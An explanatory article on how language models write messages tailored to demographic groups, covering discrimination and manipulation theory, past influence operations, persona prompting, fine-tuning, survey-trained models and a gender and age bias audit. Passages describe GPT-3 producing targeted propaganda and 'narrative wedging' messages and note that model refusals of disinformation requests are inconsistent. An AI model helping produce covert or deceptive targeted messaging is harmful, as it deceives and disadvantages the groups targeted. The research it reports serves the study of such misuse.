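# AI-written text aimed at particular demographic groups and communities: how it is made, what it does, and when it becomes discrimination or manipulation

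## Targeting, tailoring and the lines that can be crossed

AI-written targeted text is text that a language model produces for a particular group of people, such as women, pensioners or Spanish speakers. A language model is a program, trained on enormous amounts of writing, that generates text on request; ChatGPT and Claude both run on one. Clinics, charities, shops and political campaigns use targeted text, and so do fraudsters and foreign propagandists. They all use roughly the same technique, so nobody can tell from the technique alone whether a message is a courtesy, discrimination or manipulation.

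A flu-vaccine reminder is a harmless example of tailoring. A clinic's standard text might say that flu vaccines are free this month, that the clinic opens on Saturdays, and that patients can book by phone. A nurse rewrites it for patients over 70, putting the phone number first and adding that flu sends far more older people to hospital than younger ones. She then rewrites it in Spanish for parents of small children, adding that the whole family can come in one visit.

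*Targeting* is choosing the group that a message is for. *Tailoring* is changing the wording, themes or arguments to suit that group. *Delivery* determines who actually sees the message. If the clinic posts letters, delivery is simple. If it buys advertisements on a social network, the platform's algorithm selects which of the eligible people see them, and more mothers than fathers may see them even though the clinic asked for both. It is useful to distinguish these steps because each can go wrong separately, as when the nurse writes two excellent messages but the Spanish one reaches almost nobody.

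*Microtargeting* is tailoring to narrow groups or individuals, using data about them. A *proxy* is a feature that correlates with a protected trait (such as race, sex, age or religion) but isn't one itself. Language, postcode and writing style are all proxies. A clinic that selects its Spanish-speaking patients has roughly selected an ethnic group, even if nobody there thought of it that way.

People targeted and tailored by hand long before language models, sometimes viciously. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company acting at the Kremlin's direction, ran a *covert influence operation* in the United States, an organised attempt to sway opinion by people who hide who they are. The Senate Intelligence Committee, in *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019), found that the agency's staff targeted no group of Americans more than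 Black Americans. One of their pages, "Blacktivist", drew 11.2 million engagements from Facebook users. Much of what their invented characters posted was innocuous and served to build a following, but occasional posts had a further purpose. For Black audiences, those included "Our Votes Don't Matter" and "Don't Vote At All". The committee's figures count posts and reactions, so they don't show how many people stayed at home. Four years later two American political operatives, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, made a cruder attempt. They posed as a civil rights organisation called Project 1599, according to Newsday's *NYS AG James*, and sent robocalls (automated calls that play a recording) to numbers in mostly Black neighbourhoods in five states. The recording falsely warned that people who voted by mail risked arrest, debt collection and forced vaccination. One New York voter was so distressed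 that he withdrew his registration, Our Time Press reported. The pair pleaded guilty to telecommunications fraud in Ohio in 2022, according to Newsday, and later conceded a $1 million judgment in New York. In Michigan they pleaded no contest, and a judge gave each of them a year's probation, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Burkman and Wohl Sentenced for Intimidating Voters in Robocall Case* (2025).

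Both schemes faced limits that a language model loosens. The Russians had to pay for labour. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the agency cost about $1.25 million a month to run, and its staff produced more than 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets. Its paid advertisements, which got most of the early press attention, cost only about $100,000 over two years. With a model, someone writes the instruction once, and each further version costs very little. The instruction might say that the reader is a woman of 75, which is called *demographic conditioning*. Writing is no longer the expensive part of an influence operation, but someone still has to open the accounts, stop the platforms from closing them and find an audience.

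Writing in another language also used to mean paying someone who knew it well. A propaganda office in St Petersburg needed people who could pass for Americans, and a clinic needed a nurse who spoke Spanish. Current models write fluent Spanish and many other languages, and can switch register from a legal notice to a teenager's texts. The clinic arguably gains more than the propagandist, since no clinic could have afforded forty translators.

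The biggest change may be live conversation. The robocall was a fixed recording and could not respond to a listener's doubts, but a model can. If a patient writes back that last year's vaccine made her ill, she gets a reply about that, at any hour. The tailoring continues after the first message, drawing on what the recipient says in each reply. This is useful when the sender is a clinic, but rather alarming when it is someone like Wohl or Burkman.

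### When a message discriminates

Lawyers distinguish two basic forms of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as when a clinic offers Saturday appointments to men but not to women. *Disparate impact* occurs when a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others without adequate justification, even if nobody intends it. For example, a clinic might move all booking to a smartphone app, and its oldest patients might stop coming as a result.

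Every message tailored by age or sex is, literally, a case of different treatment. The nurse wrote about hospital stays to patients over 70 because they are over 70. It would be silly to object to that, since it doesn't harm the older patients and the fact is more useful to them than to anyone else. Different treatment becomes a problem when it leaves people worse off, which can happen in two separate ways.

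One is *exclusion from an offer*. It can be total, as when a job advertisement never reaches women, a problem at the centre of American disputes over online advertising. It can also be hard to notice. Suppose the version for the over-70s leaves out the Saturday opening because the writer assumed that retired people are free all week. Everything in it is true and polite, but a 72-year-old who still works Monday to Friday never learns that she could come on Saturday.

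The other is *demeaning portrayal*. Everyone receives the message and the same offer, but the version for older patients uses babyish sentences and assumes that a daughter will do the booking. Older patients can still get an appointment, but they learn that the clinic sees them as childish and dependent. Rules about access to jobs, housing or credit offer little protection against this.

Both harms are hard to spot because each reader sees only one version. The 72-year-old cannot compare her letter with the one her son received, so somebody has to collect the versions and compare them. This is more pressing when a widely used model writes the text. A nurse's stereotype of pensioners spoils one mailing, but the same stereotype in the model appears in the mailings of every organisation that relies on it.

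### When a message manipulates

Manipulation is harder to define. In an especially influential account, *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue that a manipulator interferes with how a person decides, by "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, leave the person's judgement intact. Persuading people means appealing openly to their judgement with arguments or incentives. A car dealership manager who wants her staff to work late can point out that summer customers shop late, or offer overtime pay. Coercing people means removing every acceptable option but one, as the manager does if she threatens to sack her staff. They may hate this, but they know what is going on and why they gave in.

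People rarely know every cause of their choices, so Susser and colleagues judge whether an influence is hidden by the assumptions that people ordinarily and reasonably make. A smoker who sees a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet can work out roughly that the health authorities want to discourage her from smoking. If the alcohol lobby had actually bribed officials to print the picture, hoping that smokers would turn to drink, the influence would be hidden even though the picture was visible. A true statement can therefore be manipulative. Minnesota told its citizens that 90 per cent of them pay their taxes, in order to get the rest to pay. Susser and colleagues consider this "plausibly manipulative", depending on how officials put it. A flu vaccination reminder with the line "nine in ten of your neighbours have had theirs" would raise the same doubt.

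Their shorter paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), includes exploiting weaknesses in its definition of online manipulation. The longer article treats this as the usual means of manipulation, but the only strict requirement is that the influence be hidden. Targeting makes matters worse because a strategy fitted to someone's particular weaknesses is more likely to work. Their clearest example is a leaked Facebook document from 2017 about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". Facebook called the press report misleading and denied that the work was for targeting advertisements.

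Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, rejects hiddenness as the test for manipulation, using an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and spends a weekend openly telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. Janice feels dreadful and cancels. Klenk, like Barnhill, calls this manipulation. Susser and colleagues deny that an open guilt trip like this can be manipulation. In their view, if Janice could not resist, Mike coerced her, and if she could, she knowingly gave in to a bad reason.

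For Klenk, Mike is a manipulator because he is careless in a specific way. He wants Janice to do something, and he uses guilt because it works, without regard to whether it will show her whatever reasons she has for doing it. Klenk has since renamed this the "indifference" view. *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that "careless" made readers think of lazy people, when manipulators are often meticulous schemers.

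Klenk also has an argument that does not depend on anyone's reaction to Janice and Mike. If manipulation has to be hidden, a trick stops being manipulation when the target sees through it, even though the trickster did nothing differently. Policymakers might then conclude that they should educate the public and leave the tricksters alone. Susser and colleagues can at least partly answer this. They concede that manipulation, strictly speaking, requires success, so they mostly judge *manipulative practices*, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. By that standard, one can condemn the 2016 campaign without knowing how many votes it changed.

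The dispute bears directly on messages for demographic groups. Klenk imagines Zaire, a marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows precisely how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she begins to doubt her plan not to have children. If manipulation must be hidden, this would not seem to qualify. Klenk thinks it clearly does, and that her seeing through it makes it more disturbing. His view also seems to cover a clinic that tries twenty wordings of an honest reminder and keeps whichever fills the most appointments, since the clinic looks indifferent to reasons in his sense. Klenk can accept this because he does not think manipulation is always wrong (parents do it to small children), but then calling a message manipulative does little to settle whether it is wrong.

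The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes serious objections to all the main accounts of manipulation. Definitions based on hidden influence or trickery have trouble accounting for nagging and peer pressure, and some philosophers doubt that a definition is possible. A workable compromise for judging messages, close to one that Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978, is to define manipulation as influence that gets round a person's judgement through deception, concealment or a known weakness. This definition covers both Mike's guilt trip and the bribed official's cigarette packet.

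### Five questions for any message

Barnhill has also suggested that we can make progress without an agreed definition of manipulation by identifying the feature that makes an influence look suspect and asking whether that kind of influence is a problem. The same approach works for discrimination. Five questions cover most of what can go wrong when someone writes for a group.

1. **Is the sender honest about who they are?** The clinic puts its name on the letter. Wohl and Burkman borrowed the standing of a civil rights group. Swindlers who claim membership of their victims' community to win trust commit what is known as *affinity fraud*.

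2. **Is the content true?** The robocall fails at once. A pass is worth less than it seems, though: John Kelly, a network analyst who advised the Senate Intelligence Committee, told it that propagandists publish mostly factual material so that people take them seriously.

3. **Does it serve or harm the recipient?** A flu vaccine serves the patient. Few philosophers, however, hold that manipulation is wrong only when it does harm, so a good purpose does not excuse everything done in its name.

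4. **Does it exploit a weakness?** Fear, loneliness, a poor grasp of the language and a well-founded distrust of the police can all serve. This is the hardest of the five to answer, because a considerate sender also writes with people's fears in mind. Telling a 75-year-old how dangerous flu is may frighten her, but it also gives her a reason she can check and weigh. Threatening her with debt collectors does not.

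5. **Does the group lose access to something others get?** It might be a Saturday appointment or the sight of a job advertisement. In 2020 it was a safe way to vote during a pandemic.

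## How a model is made to write for a group, from GPT-3 to current models

The Russian campaign of 2016 relied on hundreds of people. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model that could continue almost any text. Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tested how much of a propagandist's writing it could take over and published the results in 2021 as *Truth, Lies, and Automation*. The experiment is dated, but it shows how much help a model needed five years ago to write for a racial or religious group.

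### GPT-3 and its human editors

The team gave GPT-3 six tasks, ranging from writing short posts on a theme such as climate change denial to inventing new conspiracy theories. The task closest to targeted text was *narrative wedging*, in which GPT-3 wrote messages for members of a particular group, meant either to get them to do something or to set people against each other. The team used eleven prompts, the texts a person gives a model to work from, for this task. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large Stanford comparison of models that reused these prompts, reports that some asked for messages urging Christians, Jews or Muslims to vote Democratic, vote Republican or not vote, while others asked for divisive messages, such as anti-Black racism.

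People wrote the prompts and judged the output. CSET concluded that such a human-machine team could produce credible targeted messages "in just minutes", though it was troubled by the stereotypes and racist language in them. GPT-3 needed little help to write short variations on a theme, but when the team tested messages about sanctions on China on survey respondents, people first picked the five that respondents would see. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* reported that Buchanan and his colleagues imagined a future campaign in which a few managers instruct a machine and choose the best of its output.

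GPT-3 also had weaknesses, such as losing coherence in longer pieces and drifting towards extreme views. When the team asked for articles in the style of particular newspapers, its own automatic classifier matched only 52 per cent of the New York Times attempts to that paper. The Next Web's *GPT-3's ability to 'write disinformation' is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) objected that the system was useful only for tweet-sized snippets, and only after heavy human curation. It also argued that a troll farm could find good material more cheaply by copying popular posts from a radical forum. These objections were fair in 2021, but the one about length and curation is now out of date.

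A more lasting criticism is that Buchanan and his colleagues graded the output themselves, and graded only one model. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* put the same eleven prompts to six models and had three crowdworkers rate each message from −1 (no) to 1 (yes). A later version of GPT-3 averaged 0.94 for sounding like a social media post, 0.73 for serving the intended goal and 0.27 for addressing the intended audience. No model scored above 0.36 for audience, and the differences between models on that question were not statistically significant. These scores may be too high, because crowdworkers can miss flaws that an expert would catch, or too low, because a determined propagandist would have worked harder on the prompts. Still, the models of 2022 were clearly better at imitating the style of a post than at addressing its intended audience.

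OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI expected GPT-4 to be better than GPT-3 at producing "realistic, targeted content", and that testers found it could rival human propagandists in many domains, especially with a human editor. Current models have removed most of the remaining labour. Given one sentence naming the readers, they write a coherent letter, notice or series of posts of any reasonable length, and the first draft is usually fit to send once somebody has checked the facts.

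Refusal is now a more common obstacle to generating hostile material than lack of skill. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) reports that GPT-3 fulfilled 80 of 102 requests for false tweets in a test by Spitale and colleagues. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, refused even to choose an answer to a survey question about reducing the number of voting stations in Democratic-leaning areas. Refusals are inconsistent, as the title of the 2024 study suggests.

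### Naming the audience in an instruction

Suppose a town council is changing its recycling rules. From 1 September, glass goes into a new green box instead of the blue bin, and lorries collect it every other Tuesday. The council wants one notice for students in shared rented houses and another for retired homeowners.

In demographic conditioning, the simplest method, a user pastes a standard notice into the prompt and names the intended readers, such as "retired homeowners". The user adds no information about actual members of the group, and the model itself does not change. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word given all the text so far, so naming the readers changes which words are likely.

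The student version will probably be short. It might mention bottles after a party and warn that five housemates share one box. The homeowners' version will probably be longer and more formal, with jam jars, a telephone number and perhaps an offer of help for anyone who can't carry the box to the kerb. Some of this is sensible, since many students do move house in September. But the telephone number belongs in both versions, and the offer of help is false if the council has no such service. The model has filled the gaps with what people tend to write about students and pensioners, which is also how stereotypes enter the text.

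A better instruction gives the model the readers' circumstances as well as their label, for example that they moved in this month, have never seen a collection calendar, and share one box between five. The council can also list the facts that every version must contain. The resulting notice suits a house of young nurses just as well, so the council might decide that "students" was the wrong group.

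To measure success, the council can check each version against the list of facts and ask readers whether it suits them. Better still, it can count the bottles in the blue bins in October. (Whether a tailored notice moves people more than a good standard one is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

### Giving the model a persona

Persona prompting tells the model to answer as if it belonged to the group. Lisa Argyle and colleagues brought the method into social science with *Out of One, Many* (2022). They gave GPT-3 a short backstory for each of thousands of participants in American surveys from 2012, 2016 and 2020, based on that person's demographic details, and compared its answers with the participants' own. GPT-3 met all four of their criteria for *algorithmic fidelity*, the degree to which a model reproduces the patterns of attitudes found in real groups. They argued that the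 model had many political biases rather than one, and that the backstory determined which ones appeared in its answers.

Later results have been much less favorable, and part of the reason may be how companies now finish training their models. The GPT-3 of 2020 was a *base model*, which has learned only to continue text. Companies turn a base model into a helpful assistant by *post-training*, which is further training on examples and ratings of good answers. Almost everyone who uses a chatbot is using a post-trained model.

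*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of three small open models. Each version played members of the American public in general and of six groups, including Republicans, Protestants and upper-income people. It gave free-form interview answers to 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. Another model then sorted each answer into one of the four options that Pew's respondents had chosen from.

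Their simplest measure, *total variation distance*, is the share of answers that would have to move to a different option for the model's results to match the real ones. The post-trained models misplaced 37 to 46 per cent of answers on average. Spreading the answers evenly over the four options, which requires no knowledge of the respondents, would have misplaced 27 per cent. The base models misplaced 25 to 27 per cent, little or no better than the even spread, although they did better on a second measure that gives credit for near misses.

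The kind of error matters more for anyone writing to a group. The post-trained models made the differences between groups about twice as large as they really are, while the base models shrank them to about 70 per cent of their real size. The post-trained models' answers were also 8 to 14 times more alike in their word pairs than the base models' answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training leaves a single assistant character, which then has to play the Republican or the Protestant, and that much of the variety is lost in the process. They concede that post-training may simply reduce variety without creating such a character. Either way, a post-trained model playing a retired homeowner is likely to give answers more typical of that group than most real retired homeowners would.

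Models can also fail in the opposite way, by barely changing their answers when the prompt names a different group. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) tested Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, on 169 combinations of traits such as Asian and Hindu, or under 30 and Democratic. Replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved the predicted answers by less than 2 per cent of the model's error, and not reliably towards the new group's real views. Yet Robbani found places inside the network where the arrangement of the groups matched their real differences fairly well, with correlations of up to about 0.6. The match was weakest for combinations of race and religion. The model had therefore learned a good deal about how American groups differ, but very little of this information affected its answers. Some of the models in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* also answered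 in their default voice despite being given a detailed backstory.

A model can therefore exaggerate a persona or ignore it. The two 2026 results conflict less than they seem to, because Robbani measured small shifts in the probabilities of fixed survey answers, while Grief-Albert and colleagues had models talk freely in character, which leaves far more room for caricature. Both studies used small models. Outside researchers cannot run the same comparison on the largest models, because the companies that make them do not release the base versions.

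A persona is mostly unhelpful for the recycling notice. A model told to be a second-year student might write "so apparently glass has its own box now, who's dealing with it?" This could pass for a message in a house group chat, but it leaves out the date, the collection day and the council's name.

### Supplying sample posts or survey figures

A writer can put real material from the group into the prompt instead of relying on what the model absorbed in training. GPT-3 made this practical. In 2019 researchers had to train its predecessor, GPT-2, on extremist writing before it could produce convincing imitations. A year later a few sample posts or emails in the prompt were enough, according to *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020). The output takes on the samples' vocabulary, length, tone and preoccupations, but the model itself does not change, so the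 effect ends when the samples are removed. Researchers measure success by testing whether readers or a classifier can tell the imitations from real posts.

Samples of opinion have worked less well than samples of style. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) gave four models five survey questions, with the real distribution of answers to each, and asked them to predict the answers to a similar question. On questions from Pew surveys, every model did worse than with the best persona prompt. Suh and colleagues suspect that the rigid format they required was partly responsible. The models were also all base models from 2023 and 2024, so a current assistant may well make better use of such figures.

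The council could use both kinds of material. Its best samples are probably the questions residents sent in after the rules last changed. Students may have asked who pays if a housemate contaminates the box, and homeowners whether they must remove the lids from jars. If a survey found that most student households didn't know their collection day, their notice should give it in the first line. Samples of students chatting to each other would make the notice sound like a student without making it clearer.

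### Fine-tuning on a community's writing

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes a model's *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers that determine which word it predicts next. This makes the group's way of writing the model's default.

In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on tweets by Democrats and another on tweets by Republicans. They counted Twitter users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. Each model was trained on about 4.76 million tweets, all from before mid-April 2020. After the words "Dr. Fauci is a", the Democratic model's most likely next word was "hero" and the Republican model's was "liar", with "joke" a close second.

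The team tested the models against a national survey from the same month, in which voters rated 30 public figures and groups, from Joe Biden to labour unions. Each model wrote 1,000 continuations about each person or group, and a separate program scored them as positive or negative. The team predicted that the side with the more positive average liked that person or group more. The fine-tuned models got 97.3 per cent right. GPT-3, a much larger model that the team only told to speak "as a Democrat" or "as a Republican", got 93.3 per cent with its best prompt.

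With only 30 items, that is weak evidence for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models averaged about 29 correct over five runs, while GPT-3 got 28, as did simply searching the tweets for each surname and averaging their tone. The result also depended on the wording, and fell to 84.7 per cent when the prompt was a bare name. The test was also easy because it measured only which party was warmer, not how warm either one was or how much its members disagreed.

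Jiang and colleagues also report that, for one type of prompt, 65 per cent of the Republican model's tweets and 70 per cent of the Democratic model's already appeared word for word (ignoring capital letters) in the training data. To reduce repetition, they suggest fewer rounds of training and a less rigid way of choosing words. Repeating real tweets may be acceptable in a model used to find out what a community thinks, but it is a serious flaw in one meant to write something new.

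If the council fine-tuned a model on posts from a student forum, the model would write convincing complaints about bins and might repeat last year's collection day. It would do better to fine-tune on a few hundred notices it had already sent to students, ideally ones that worked. The method is the same, but the model would learn to write for students rather than as one. Either approach would hardly be worthwhile for a single change of recycling rules, but fine-tuning on past notices might be for a council that sends thousands of letters a year.

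### Training on survey answers

Social media overrepresents people who post a lot, and few posts come with reliable information about who wrote them. Both problems are smaller in surveys, because pollsters choose and weight their samples to represent the population and record each respondent's age, education, party and so on.

Suh and colleagues used this to build SubPOP, a collection of 3,362 survey questions and about 70,000 records of how a particular group answered a particular question. Each training example gives the model a group, such as people living in the South, and a question with its possible answers. One question asks how likely it is these days that a woman will lose out on a job to an equally or less qualified man. The model assigns a probability to each answer, and training adjusts it towards the percentages that the real group gave. The quantity it reduces is the *Kullback–Leibler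 divergence*:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · log [p(a) / q(a)]

Here p(a) is the share of the real group that chose answer a, q(a) is the model's probability for that answer, and the sum runs over all answers. The sum is zero if the model matches the group exactly. It grows quickly if the model gives a tiny probability to an answer many people chose, so training pushes the model to cover minority views within a group and not just the most popular one.

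They tested the result with *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how many answers are in the wrong place and how far they have to move. Putting a "very likely" voter under "very unlikely" adds three times as much to the distance as putting them under "somewhat likely". The figures below, from Suh and colleagues, are average distances (lower is better) over 22 groups for two of Meta's Llama models, on Pew questions that were not in the training data.

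| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading answers evenly | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| Persona given as a question and answer | 0.173 | 0.138 |
| Persona given as a first-person statement | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Instruction to answer "as if" in the group | 0.195 | 0.209 |
| Five survey examples in the prompt | 0.186 | 0.166 |
| Training on SubPOP | 0.106 | 0.094 |
| A fresh sample of the real respondents | 0.031 | 0.031 |

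Prompting barely helped the smaller model, and whether the larger one beat an even spread depended on the prompt's wording. Training helped both a great deal. Suh and colleagues report that it cut error by 32 to 46 per cent compared with the best alternative, although their published averages for the four models on these questions give a range of 32 to 40 per cent. Training also improved results on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The larger model's error on those questions fell from 0.160 to 0.096.

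Suh and colleagues tested whether the trained model was responding to the group in the prompt or had only got better at predicting Americans in general. They asked for one education group's answers and compared them with another's. In the trained model, the mismatch grew with the gap in education between the two groups, as it does among real people. The untrained model showed no such pattern. Training also helped with groups it had left out. SubPOP's training data had no age groups, yet the smaller model's error fell from 0.185 to 0.096 for people aged 18 to 29, and from 0.195 to 0.115 for those over 65.

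A large gap remains between 0.094 and the 0.031 of a fresh human sample, and more data closes it slowly. A quarter of SubPOP produced about three quarters of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data as they had to reach 0.07.

They also tested an existing system, Modular Pluralism, which combines several models fine-tuned on the writing of different communities. It named a group's most popular answer more often than plain prompting did, cutting the error rate from 72.7 to 55.6 per cent. But its Wasserstein distance was 0.285, far worse than the score for an even spread of answers. Community posts may help a model find the majority view, but they seem a poor guide to how many people disagree, a weakness that CommunityLM's test could not have revealed.

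A model trained in this way gives the council percentages instead of a notice. It might predict that most people over 65 would call themselves very confident about sorting their rubbish, but that far fewer people under 30 would. The council could then explain the basics to students and tell homeowners only what has changed. The council should first ask some residents the same question, because the model was trained on national surveys about politics and society, which don't cover rubbish collection in this town.

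### Writing as a member and writing for one

Writing well for a group and sounding like its members are different skills, and models can have one without the other. A 35-year-old nurse can write an excellent letter to 75-year-old patients without sounding 75. She needs to know what they already understand, what worries them and what they can easily do.

Grief-Albert and colleagues supply the best recent evidence that a model can describe a group's opinions fairly well but imitate its members badly. They gave the same models a second task, which was to estimate what percentage of a group would choose each answer rather than to play its members. On this task, post-training helped in two of the three pairs of models. The largest post-trained model misplaced 43 per cent of answers when it played the groups, but only about 19 per cent when it described them. Claude Opus 4.6, a far more capable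 model that they tested only on the second task, misplaced 14 per cent.

The council should therefore ask a current assistant what new student tenants will probably find confusing about glass collection, check the answer against questions residents have actually sent in, and then ask for a notice that covers those points in the council's own voice. Asking the model to write as a student relies on the weaker of its two skills. The notice may also read as if a fellow student had sent it, which is a problem of honesty as well as style.

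Applying these opinion-survey results to recycling notices is an inference, though. Knowing that 60 per cent of a group favours higher taxes doesn't tell you how to explain something to them, and none of the survey measures tests whether readers can follow a message. The 2022 scores come closer, because crowdworkers rated style and audience separately and found the models much better at style. Those models are long out of date, and a current one would surely do better on both. But a score for sounding like the group would still be a poor guide to whether students who read the notice put the right box out on Tuesday.

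## An audit of messages written for men, women, the young and the old

A researcher needs many messages on one subject, with only the intended reader changed, to find out whether a model habitually writes differently for women than for men. Tunazzina Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, collected such messages from three models released in 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama-3.3 and Mistral-Large-2.1). Some promoted clean energy, and others were "pro-energy", Islam's term for supporting oil, gas and coal.

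In the bare-prompt setting, Islam gave each model only a gender, one of four age groups and a position on energy, so each model wrote 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 messages, or 48 in all. In the context-rich setting, Islam added one of five American regions and a theme, such as patriotism or the economy. There were five pro-energy themes and six clean-energy ones, so each model wrote 2 × 4 × 5 × 11 = 440 messages, or 1,320 in all.

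Each model wrote only eight of the 48 bare-prompt messages for each gender, and four for each age group. Averages over so few messages vary too much for a statistical test, so Islam did not use these messages to study tone or forcefulness. They support only findings about word choice, and even for those Islam had to group words into categories, such as "agentic" (ambitious, independent, determined) and "personal" (home, family, grandchildren).

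### Counting words

Islam compares word choice with an *odds ratio*, which shows how much more typical a word is of one set of messages than of another. In the paper's worked example, "driven" accounts for 25 of the 500 adjectives in messages for men and 10 of the 600 in messages for women. Islam adds 1 to each count so that a word missing from one side doesn't lead to division by zero:

odds ratio = [(25 + 1) / (500 − 25 + 1)] ÷ [(10 + 1) / (600 − 10 + 1)] ≈ 2.93

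(The paper prints 2.47, but its formula gives 2.93.) A ratio above 1 means the word is more typical of the messages for men, and a ratio below 1 means it is more typical of those for women.

With bare prompts, all three models used agentic words more for men, with ratios of 4.03 for GPT-4o, 1.44 for Llama and 4.20 for Mistral. All three used personal words more for women, with ratios of 0.40 to 0.44. Other categories were less consistent. For example, GPT-4o used words about ability more for women (0.33), while Llama used them more for men (2.66). A ratio of 4 can come from a handful of words. If each gender's messages contained 40 category words, three agentic words for men and none for women would give 4.3.

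The bare-prompt figures for age are harder to trust. They are supposed to compare each age group with the other three, and Islam reads them as showing that models use warmer language for older people. But the published ratios for cold words are below 1 for all four groups in all three models, and the ratios for warm words are above 1 for all four. The groups can't all get fewer cold words or more warm words than the others, so these numbers can't have come from the formula in the paper.

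The context-rich messages provide more evidence. GPT-4o's most typical words for men included "trailblazer", "adventure" and "success", and for women "comfort", "home" and "warm". Many of the other two models' most typical words were forms of address, such as "guy", "dude" and "bro" for men and "lady" and "sister" for women. These are hardly evidence of a stereotype, since Islam had asked for messages to men and women. Llama's list for women also included "independent" and "empowered".

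The clearest age difference was in formality. All three models wrote less formally for people aged 18 to 24 than for any older group. Llama was also significantly more formal with women than with men, but the other two models were not.

### Scoring how forceful a message is

Islam also devised a *Persuasion Bias Index* (PBI), which adds up three features of a message:

PBI = A + M + 0.1 × (number of imperatives)

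A stands for agency. It is (high − low) / (high + low), where "high" and "low" are the numbers of high-agency and low-agency verbs, according to a published word list. High-agency verbs present whoever performs them as in control. M stands for modal certainty and is calculated the same way from the numbers of certain words, such as "will" and "must", and hedges, such as "might" and "could". Both run from −1 to 1. Imperatives are commands, such as "switch" or "call".

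Two invented messages show how the scoring works. In this example, "lead", "build" and "help" are treated as high-agency verbs, "need" as a low-agency verb, and all other verbs as absent from the list.

- "Lead your street. Build a solar roof. It will pay." There are two high-agency verbs and no low-agency ones, so A = 1. There is one certain word and no hedge, so M = 1. Two commands add 0.2, for a total of 2.2.
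- "A solar roof could help your family. You may need a grant first. Call us." There is one verb of each kind, so A = 0. There are two hedges and no certain words, so M = −1. One command adds 0.1, for a total of −0.9.

The first message is pushier, but it may not be more persuasive, since the second mentions a grant and offers help, and Islam did not test any messages on readers. "Forcefulness" would be a better name for what the index measures, and even as a measure of that it is crude, because it counts "can" as a hedge. One of Mistral's messages for women includes "let's lead the charge!" and ends "Together, we can power progress", yet it scores −1.70, close to the bottom of the scale.

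The table gives the average index for each group of readers in the context-rich setting.

| Readers | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3 | Mistral-Large-2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.33 | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| Men | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Aged 18–24 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Aged 25–44 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Aged 45–64 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

GPT-4o and Llama were significantly more forceful with men than with women. Mistral's difference was small enough to be due to chance. The difference in certainty was the most consistent, with all three models scoring significantly higher when writing for men, by 0.12 to 0.14. A short message usually scores exactly −1, 0 or 1 for certainty, so this is roughly equivalent to one message in eight moving up a step. Average certainty scores were below zero for both sexes, meaning hedging outweighed certainty, but they were lower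 for women.

The other two components show no such agreement. Only GPT-4o's messages had significantly higher agency for men. Islam could score agency in just 298 of GPT-4o's 440 messages, 241 of Mistral's and 70 of Llama's, because the rest contained no verbs from the list. Those messages count as 0 in the index. All three models gave women slightly more commands than men, but the difference was significant only for Mistral.

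The models' results for age conflict. GPT-4o was most forceful with people aged 45 to 64 and least forceful with those over 65, and the difference was significant. Mistral showed the reverse pattern, though its difference narrowly missed significance. Llama's overall scores for those two groups did not differ significantly. No model's highest score was for 18- to 24-year-olds, although Islam's abstract describes messages for young people as more assertive.

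Islam also concludes that adding context makes the disparities larger. The audit can't really show this, because Islam calculated formality and the index only for the context-rich messages, so there are no bare-prompt figures to compare them with. The audit does establish that three models from 2024 hedged a little more when writing to women about energy than when writing to men.

### Is a different style a harm?

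The obvious objection to Islam's audit is that tailoring a message is supposed to change its style. A charity that asks for a message to 20-year-olds doesn't want the letter it sends to pensioners. If the models write less formally for young adults, they are following the request, and it is hard to name anyone this harms.

This reply is right about style in general, but it assumes that the model has adapted to the readers and not to a stereotype of them. Islam's method cannot distinguish the two, because it compares messages for women with messages for men, and neither with what women or men would like to read. It also isn't clear which sex the hedging disadvantages. "Solar panels could cut your bills" is less forceful than "solar panels will cut your bills", but for many houses it is more accurate.

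A stronger complaint would be that one group gets less information. Islam assigned the themes, so men and women received the economic argument equally often. If a campaign let the model choose the argument, men might get messages about savings and women messages about sea turtles ("turtle" was one of GPT-4o's most typical nouns for women). That would be closer to excluding a group from an offer, and the context-rich half of the audit could not have detected it.

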